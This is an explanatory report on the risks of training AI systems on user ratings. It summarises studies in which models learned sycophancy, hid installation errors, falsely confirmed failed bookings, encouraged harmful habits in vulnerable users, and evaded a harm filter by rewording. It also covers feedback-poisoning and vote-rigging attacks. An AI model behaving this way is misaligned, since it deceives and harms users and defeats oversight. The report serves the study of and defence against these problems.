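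Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. If a claimant was already furious, the models predicted a bad rating even for an excellent reply.

These are observations from development, and Nie and colleagues don't report a separate experiment for each. They also cite the failure of their twelfth version, which they had optimised too hard against a reward model. On user conversations, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual win rate of 50–65%. On internal test conversations the win rate was 43.7%, and in the live test users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Afterwards, the team treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

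Two of the signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation, were kept for ranking answers in rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if it clears a threshold. Predicted user reactions added to the score, but it came mainly from a reward model trained on comparisons by paid annotators. The signals could therefore only help decide between answers the model had already produced.

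### Corrections inside conversations

When a claimant replies "but the pipe burst overnight", the insurer learns more than it would from a star rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such replies in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. In 109 conversations that they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

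Users' praise was a poor guide to quality. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Feedback was also hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback.

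They then trained two small language models on feedback from each collection. Training with KTO, which encourages answers that drew praise and discourages those that drew complaints, had mixed results. On a benchmark of long, complex requests, one model scored lower after training on either collection. The other model's score barely changed with one collection and rose substantially with the other.

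Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised answer to address the user's complaint, then trained the small models on the rewritten versions. They trained other copies on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. Using the complaints gave better scores in three of four comparisons on short questions, but worse scores in all four on the complex requests. They suggest that the complex requests were already clear, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions.

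The models were small and are now old, so stronger ones might make better use of complaints. But the noise comes largely from the users, and a better model would still have to work out which users were right.

### Diagnosis, ranking or direct reward

The evidence is strongest for using feedback to diagnose problems, reasonable for using it to rank answers, and weakest for using it directly as a reward.

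The best case for direct reward comes from video recommendation. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, trained its recommender on how long people watched. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so engineers compared each viewing with the same user's viewings of videos of similar length. The top quarter counted as good, and an explicit dislike counted as bad. In a live test, the full new system, which also had a new architecture, increased time spent in the company's two apps by 0.47% and 0.74%.

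Watch time avoids some of the problems with hearts. Every viewer produces it, so it has much less response bias, and a recommender chooses among existing videos, so it can't write a farewell to earn a reaction. The insurer's AI, however, writes its own letters, and few claimants rate them. Longer viewing is the platform's goal, but not necessarily the viewer's. In a separate test, views of new videos without an audience fell by 45% and 37% on the two apps.

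*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) first used simulated users to test different signals for ranking answers from Ash, a mental health chatbot. Choosing the answers most likely to win agreement raised predicted return visits almost as much as the paper's best-balanced mix of signals, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Choosing answers that drew long messages increased signs of distress.

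They settled on a mix of 26 signals, used it to rank the chatbot's own answers, and tuned the model on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. In a live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. When they used the same mix as a direct reward in reinforcement learning instead, the simulated replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content. The company ran the test itself, and returning to a chatbot doesn't prove that someone's mental health has improved. Still, the same signals did less damage when they were used only to choose among answers, which supports the caution of Nie and colleagues.

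Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average score for each version on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that version received in live tests. A team could therefore use the reward model to spot an unpopular update before releasing it, but not an inaccurate one, because the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

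The insurer would get the most from its ratings by using them to choose which claims experts review. If one-star ratings for water claims doubled after an update, a handler could pull 50 of the files and look for burst pipes that the AI had mistaken for slow leaks. If an angry customer had given a correct refusal a low rating, checking it would take her a few minutes, and the engineers would retrain the AI on her findings instead of the ratings.

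## Can training on approval teach a model to manipulate people?

If the insurer trained its AI to get higher star ratings from claimants, the AI could do so by deciding claims better or by changing what claimants think of its decisions. Training would reward both, because a claimant's rating depends on what she believes and feels when she gives it.

It can be easier for the AI to raise the rating by changing the claimant's beliefs than by correcting its decision. Suppose the AI refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of those refusals are mistakes. To correct them all, it would have to find 50 facts like the plumber's note, and at most 50 people would give a better rating. Adding a sentence that says appeals rarely succeed takes no investigation. If that sentence convinced one claimant in ten that the insurer had treated them fairly, 100 people would give a better rating, including about five to whom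 the insurer owes money. Training would then favour adding the sentence over correcting the mistakes.

Training on approval can teach a model to manipulate people even if the model doesn't plan to. The model only has to write a manipulative sentence by chance now and then for training to reinforce it. The argument fails if the model never tries anything manipulative, if people don't reward it when it does, or if another part of the training penalises manipulation heavily enough.

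### Rating what you can't see

People often rate an AI's work after seeing only part of it. For example, someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up for an answer has usually not seen the web pages the model read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what a model learns from such ratings.

Let s be everything that happened, o the part the person saw, and G(s) how good the result really was. The person has a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability she gives to each possible course of events s′ after seeing o. Her estimate of the result is then:

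G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Standard training on her comparisons maximises the average of G_obs, not of G. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number.

In one example, an AI installs software and the user sees only a log. When an installation fails, the AI can let the error message appear or suppress it. A log with no message could also mean the AI never attempted that installation. If the user isn't suspicious enough, she prefers the clean log to the one with an error, and the AI learns to hide its errors.

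Suppose the insurer's AI can't open one of a claimant's attachments. If she knew what had happened, she would give 5 stars if it had read her whole file, 2 if it had missed an attachment and told her, and 1 if it had missed one and kept quiet. When the letter mentions no problem, she thinks there is a probability p that the AI is hiding one. Her rating is then 5(1 − p) + 1p, or 5 − 4p, which is higher than the 2 stars she would give after a warning whenever p is below 75%. Few claimants are that suspicious, so training would favour leaving the warning out, even though claimants are better off with it.

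Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means raising ratings by making people overestimate the result. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the AI does worse work to stop people underestimating the result. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, the insurer's AI might fill three pages listing every document it had read.

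They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the person isn't actually the best, it must involve at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what she sees. It also assumes that she compares options by their expected value, with some noise, an assumption they consider optimistic about people. The result describes the behaviour that the training rewards, which a real model may not fully learn. Their experiments used only very simple installation tasks.

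### ChatGPT in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

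OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its training data was.

The model generally did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the model.

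The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates their effects, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. A shorter OpenAI post from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

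The user test gave no warning because it measured whether people liked the model, which the new reward signal also measured. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, and only they noticed a problem.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's judgement and user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and might let volunteers try some models early.

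The case shows that a large company's model can become more sycophantic after engineers add user ratings to its existing rewards, and that ordinary testing can miss the change. OpenAI didn't report that the model had deceived users about facts or singled out vulnerable people.

### Four settings with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether approval could teach a model to do those things. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training kept it from misbehaving in nearly all of their test conversations. They then repeated the following steps until ratings stopped rising:

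1. The model talked to simulated users for one or two turns, starting from situations that another AI had written. There were about 128,000 of these in total.
2. A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on these with KTO, the method that learns from single outputs labelled good or bad, and used the new model in the next round.

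| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
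| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery was considering stealing medicines from work and selling them to buy tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

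A model with safety training can still try manipulation. Random variation in its replies was enough for the method to find what users rewarded.

The settings were artificial in ways that rewarded manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards. In the first experiments, every user also rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, and they make no claim about how common it would be.

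### When 2% of users are vulnerable

In the therapy setting, not every user would realistically reward encouragement to drink or gamble, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave good ratings when the model encouraged their habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot keeps in its memory. Vulnerable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

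Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved properly with everyone else. When two users differed only in their described character, it gave harmful advice to the vulnerable one and appropriate advice to the other.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In further tests, half of the users were vulnerable. When the groups differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. When the profiles and opening messages gave no clue, it used what people wrote later in the conversation. It made more mistakes this way, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

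Average ratings hide this kind of harm. Suppose 2% of the insurer's 10,000 daily claimants, or 200 people, will believe almost anything in a confident letter. After retraining, the AI starts to mislead them, and their approval rises from 80% to 100% while everyone else's stays at 80%. Overall approval rises to 80.4%, so the insurer's dashboard shows a small improvement.

Reading letters at random doesn't help much either. A manager who read 100 would see an average of two sent to vulnerable claimants, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. The letters to vulnerable claimants would also look ordinary unless she compared them with the claim files.

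Standard safety tests can also miss the behaviour, because their questions seldom contain the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran two kinds of test for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model, even when every user had rewarded harm. When only 2% of users had, the scores were no different from the original's.

### Safeguards that backfired

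Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety data to each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought it had solved the problem.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tested several versions of this filter, including one with a set of written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

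In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for both filters and users to recognise as harmful. A user who is given a false confirmation will find out at the airport, but one who is persuaded to stay at home may never learn that the booking failed.

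In the therapy and politics settings, the filter was good at recognising harmful replies. The model still learned to produce them, because it could learn from the borderline conversations that the filter let through.

The researchers also let one model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though it often wrote openly about manipulating people for their own good. A company could look for such passages, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

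### Evaluators who grew surer of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used paid human evaluators to measure whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. The models were again small.

In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model that was itself trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

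Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 who judged answers could read the story and had three minutes for each answer. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
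| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, evaluators' judgments after training were less accurate than chance. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers about the stories with complete confidence. Those confidence ratings are only a rough guide, because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from admitting uncertainty.

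The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's wrong answers used more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tend to write.

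### A dispute about the experiment

Researchers have often cited this experiment as evidence that normal training can produce misleading models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and dispute that it supports this claim. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.

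They found that the code had cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average length before the model being trained received it. About 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main way to earn more reward was to sound convincing.

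Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original problem didn't return. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and none of the tests with human evaluators.

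The original researchers reply to the critique in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts texts, and say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check long documents either. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

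The critique is convincing about the questions. The experiment provides little evidence about a company that gives its reward model the facts, but it is still useful evidence about one that doesn't, and the insurer could easily be such a company. A reward model that predicts stars from the refusal letter, without the claim file, has no access to the plumber's note and can only reward a letter for sounding right.

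*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the same gap in a simpler case. An answer with an invented reference looks as well sourced as one with a real reference until someone checks, and preference training usually omits that check because it is expensive.

### What real users reward

Most of the evidence about ordinary users concerns what they like, not what happens when a company trains a model on their preferences. Mitchell and colleagues report that Cheng and co-authors found sycophantic models validate users more often than people judging the same situations do. Users still preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. This suggests that people would reward flattery.

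Sharma and co-authors (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the study found patterns of "disempowerment", in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and users rated those conversations favourably. If a company trained a model on those ratings, it would reward the model for having more such conversations, although the findings don't show that training on ratings caused the ones in the study.

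Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link but can't establish that the training was the cause, because at least one of the platforms offered companionship, which may attract more lonely or troubled people.

### How far the experiments carry over

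The main reason for doubt is that the users were simulated, and a language model playing a gullible person may reward replies that no real person would. Williams and colleagues respond that only a small share of real users would have to behave this way for a model to learn manipulation, and the research on real conversations makes that plausible.

But their simulation also scored every conversation, whereas users of Meta's assistant gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. With so few ratings, a model would need far more conversations to learn which 2% of users it could exploit. A popular chatbot has enough conversations for this, but an insurer with 10,000 claims a day might not.

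The models in both experiments were small and are now old. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest more than three times the size of their main model. This suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to one model, but we can't tell from these results how today's best models would behave. They might be better at resisting the incentive or better at finding out who is vulnerable.

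Companies also rarely train on user ratings alone. Mixing in other rewards should help, but it didn't prevent the GPT-4o problem or stop Meta's assistant from learning to say goodbye too often.

Training on paid evaluators' judgements is less likely to teach a model to manipulate people individually than training on users' ratings, because the model usually has no information about the evaluator. It can learn tricks that work on most people but can't adapt them to one person. Users reveal much more about themselves, through the conversation and any memory the system keeps of earlier ones.

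### Asking later

OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Asking for ratings later helps if users have learned the truth by then. A traveller who receives a false flight confirmation might give five stars on the day of booking, but not on the day of the flight. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating this hindsight during training, which would avoid the wait.

But claimants don't always learn the truth. If the woman with the ruined floor had believed the refusal letter and paid for the repair herself, she would have given the same rating three months later. The insurer could have auditors recheck a random sample of refusals, then tell those claimants the results before asking for a rating. This would be slow and cover few claims, but the ratings would no longer depend on the letter alone.

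Long-term satisfaction can also mislead. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

### Giving user ratings less weight

Suppose the insurer scores each letter as w × predicted stars + (1 − w) × expert score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A sentence discouraging appeals raises the predicted stars by 0.2 and lowers the expert score by 0.05. Including it raises the total score when 0.2w is greater than 0.05(1 − w), or when w is above 0.2. Setting w to 0.1 would therefore be enough to remove the incentive to include the sentence.

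This works only if the experts object to the sentence. If they don't notice anything wrong, the expert score doesn't fall, and any weight above zero rewards the manipulation. A low weight therefore protects less well against subtle manipulation than against crude tricks.

The insurer can make the experts harder to fool by giving them the whole file. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. They also tried training that accounts for what the person can see. This led to the best behaviour in three of the four simple examples where standard training had failed. But the method requires knowing what people believe about the things they can't see, and even perfect knowledge of those beliefs sometimes leaves several possible explanations for their ratings.

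### Vetoes and tests for vulnerable users

Expert vetoes would have helped in April 2025 if OpenAI had acted on its testers' doubts, but those doubts were vague, while the user tests produced numbers. A veto works only if experts have the authority to delay a release before they can prove that something is wrong.

Experts also need to look at outcomes, because the booking model got past its filter by changing its wording. A reviewer who reads only the conversation sees a polite question about the weather and may not realize it is misleading, because the conversation doesn't show that the booking tool had just failed.

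To test for targeting, the insurer could give its AI two versions of each of 500 claims, one from a confident claimant and one from a claimant who seems confused or has accepted earlier refusals without complaint. If the AI discouraged appeals in 5 letters to the confident claimants and 40 to the others, the difference would be far too large to be chance. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) also deals with measuring and detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users.

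The experiment with favourite colours shows the limits of such tests, since nobody would think to test whether an AI treats people who like red differently. The insurer should therefore also run the old and new versions of its AI on a large sample of real claims and have experts examine the cases where the letters differ most. Williams and colleagues note that usually only the organisation that trained a model can check it on the kind of data it learned from. An outside auditor would need access to the insurer's records to do the same.

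## Can users rig the feedback to change the system for everyone?

So far, the people rating the insurer's letters have been honest, even when a letter misled them. But users who know that ratings change the AI can poison the feedback by rating dishonestly to influence the next version.

### Exaggeration, campaigns and planted content

Some users overstate a real preference. Suppose a claimant thinks a refusal letter is slightly too long and deserves three stars. She gives it one star because she wants shorter letters and thinks a low rating will count for more. Exaggeration is very hard to document because her rating looks the same as one from somebody who hated the letter.

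Many accounts can coordinate to file complaints against the same people, a tactic known as mass reporting. Meta (2021) reported removing a network of accounts in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other government critics for breaking its platform's rules. The network submitted hundreds of complaints, and in some cases thousands, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. The network was trying to get critics removed, not to retrain a model. But if a platform used complaints to train its moderation AI, the same tactic could affect people whom nobody had reported.

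For *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) held design workshops with 18 people, including online moderators and experts on online hate. The workshops raised the possibility that organised groups would manipulate moderation models, though this was a prediction rather than a report of an actual case.

Votes on public leaderboards are another target. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about a thousand votes could change the rankings if the site had no protection against bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new ones could raise a model's rank. Both results come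 from simulations, so they show that rigging was feasible, not that anyone had done it. The site's developers have since worked with researchers on defences such as requiring users to log in.

Users can also try to plant false or harmful content. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up language from the people who talked to it. In less than a day it was posting hateful messages, and Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack". CNN (2016) reported that Tay would also repeat whatever users told it to. Some of its posts were therefore echoes and not evidence of what it had learned, although people often cite Tay as an example of a system that users corrupted through its learning.

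A campaign can be honest. If a tenants' association asks its members to rate a confusing letter and they all give their real opinions, the insurer suddenly receives many similar ratings, and it should take them seriously.

### How 20 accounts can outvote 1,000 users

Suppose the insurer asks users to choose between two styles of letter. A thousand users vote once each, and 60% prefer style A. Then 20 other accounts cast 15 votes each for style B.

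| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users, one vote each | 600 | 400 | A |
| With 20 more accounts, 15 votes each | 600 | 700 | B |
| With the same 20 accounts, one vote each | 600 | 420 | A |
| With 201 false accounts, one vote each | 600 | 601 | B |

The 20 accounts make up 2% of the voters but cast 23% of the votes. If engineers count votes instead of people, the most active users get the most influence, whether or not they are honest. A cap of one vote per account solves this problem, but one person with 201 accounts would still get 201 votes.

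People can create false accounts in large numbers. Meta (2026) reported finding about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to stockpile accounts that would look old by the time somebody used them. A rule that ignores new accounts would not stop these.

Low turnout makes rigging easier. If only 100 of the 1,000 users vote and they split the same way, style A leads 60 to 40, and 21 false accounts can defeat it. Turnout for feedback is often much lower than 10%, as it was for hearts on Meta's assistant.

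The insurer has some protection that a free chatbot lacks. Only someone with a claim can rate a decision, so each false account would need its own policy and claim. But a firm that handles claims for 2,000 real customers could advise them all to give one star to every refusal. The cap would have no effect, because each customer would vote only once.

### What ordinary users could teach a model

In the MIT study *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether someone with an ordinary account could plant false facts or insecure code in a language model by rating its answers. The attacker could choose what to ask and how to rate each answer, but the model wrote every answer, and the attacker had no access to the training data or the company's systems.

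The researchers simulated the feedback and trained small open models on it, mainly with KTO, which learns from single ratings. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback.

The researchers first tested the model with questions that offered one true and one false answer. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented animal, it chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. In the coding test, the trained model chose the insecure version 53% of the time.

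A model choosing between two answers at random would pick the false one half the time. Results of 51% and 53% therefore suggest that the model no longer favored the right answer, not that it had firmly adopted the wrong one. The result for financial news is much stronger.

The false facts mostly failed to appear in the model's answers to open questions, the kind people usually ask a chatbot. Even when 40% of the training examples were poisoned, the model reverted to what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false information in 16% of its answers, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

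Getting the model to write insecure code was easier. It did so in 60% of open programming tasks after training with only 10% poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. Insecure code is also a greater concern for users, because it still works and they may not notice the problem.

The study also reports a separate test in which the researchers put the false examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the planted falsehoods in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave them in 93% of open answers. These results show how much preference tuning can teach a model if an attacker can add examples to the training data directly, which an ordinary user can't do.

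Adding honest feedback didn't weaken the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. But the ordinary feedback came from a general collection, so little of it would have contradicted the false news. At the insurer, honest claimants rate the same kinds of refusal that a campaign would target, so their ratings would counteract the campaign's. An attacker would probably have more success targeting a rare type of claim that hardly anyone else rates.

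The training method may matter too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. These figures look much weaker than those for KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also tested DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, but there the attacker supplied the training data. Two models learned to prefer the planted answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

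In the MIT experiments, the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed. A company that checked only such scores before a release would not notice the attack.

### Coding assistants and recommendation feeds

Users of coding assistants have more control than the attacker in the MIT study, because they can edit the assistant's suggestions. If a company learns from the edited version, the user has in effect written a training example. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, identified seven components of these assistants that can learn from feedback, including the model, the filters that block bad code and the stores of earlier answers.

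Sun and colleagues built two systems based on published designs and attacked those rather than commercial products. One looked up earlier users' corrections and showed them to the model as examples, and the other kept training its model on feedback. Both ended up suggesting harmful code or advertisements. The existing defences they examined didn't work. The system that looked up earlier corrections could pass on a harmful one without retraining, so an organisation with this kind of assistant has to check feedback before storing it as well as before training.

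*The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) simulated a social media feed for AI agents that like posts on a person's behalf. Once an agent had liked some planted posts, the system recommended more of them, including posts that were too far from the agent's interests to have appeared otherwise. The attack changed only that agent's feed, and the researchers didn't try it on a live platform. Since at least 2004, researchers have also studied "shilling", the use of fake profiles to try to promote or bury an item for all users.

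It is unclear how well such attacks would work on commercial language models. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers but could not evaluate their safeguards. An outsider usually can't find out how many ratings a company accepts from one account, which ones it discards, or how much the rest count in training. Ratings may also influence some systems much more than others. OpenAI included users' ratings in the rewards for GPT-4o, whereas Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions only to help rank answers, which limits the harm dishonest ratings can do.

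### Why an honest rating may not be the best choice

A user can gain from dishonest ratings without creating false accounts. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters that also works for letters. Suppose Maria cares only about how quickly a letter arrives, and Tom cares only about how much detail it contains. Style A scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for detail, while Style B scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for detail. The insurer uses their ratings to estimate what each of them wants, then picks the style with the higher total score for the two of them.

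| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Real value to Maria | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Real value to Tom | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value to Maria if she pretends to dislike detail | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Maria pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Maria and Tom both rate honestly, the insurer picks style A and Maria gets 0.5. If she rates as though detail bothered her as much as speed pleases her, the insurer picks style B and she gets 0.75. Tom then gets nothing, and together they are worse off.

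A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing ways of learning from several people's feedback aren't strategyproof. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

Complete protection against manipulation can also greatly reduce average satisfaction. They prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. In the form they use, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. If the insurer let Maria decide the style of every letter, nobody could gain by lying,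 but Tom's preferences would never count.

These are worst cases, and a group that largely agrees may lose little either way. The insurer can also avoid the theorem by asking a narrower question. Suppose five claimants want letters of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 words, and each is happier the closer the letters are to that length. The average is 230 words. The person who wants 400 can raise the average to 350, closer to what they want, by asking for 1,000. The median is 200 words whether that person asks for 400 or 1,000.

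A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest answers before averaging, gives only partial protection. In this example it stays at 217 words however much the person who wants 400 exaggerates. But if the person who wants 300 asks for 400, the trimmed mean rises to 250, while the median doesn't change.

The drawback of the median is that it ignores how much people care. If the two people who want long letters need a full explanation to appeal, and the others only slightly prefer short ones, the insurer should probably write more than 200 words.

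Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to feedback about several qualities at once. Their method estimates what each rater wants, takes a median for each quality, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. They prove that the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as she rates more examples, roughly halving when she rates four times as many. As the number of raters grows, the method's choice also gets closer to the best one for the group.

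The proof holds only if the system can adjust each quality without affecting the others, which isn't true if a more detailed letter takes longer to write. Each rater also has to judge many varied examples. Paid annotators could do this, but a claimant who rates one letter every few years gives the insurer far too little data. The method also treats each rater as a separate person, so false accounts control the median if they outnumber honest ones.

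### Agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, tries to make extra votes from one side count for less. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core of the calculation:

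predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average rating across all users and notes.
- i_u is how generously user u tends to rate.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice mostly reflects political orientation.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the algorithm has allowed for everything else.

The algorithm finds the values that best fit people's past ratings. A note typically needs an i_n above 0.40 to appear. If a thousand people on one side praise a note, the algorithm attributes the praise to their shared viewpoint, and i_n stays low.

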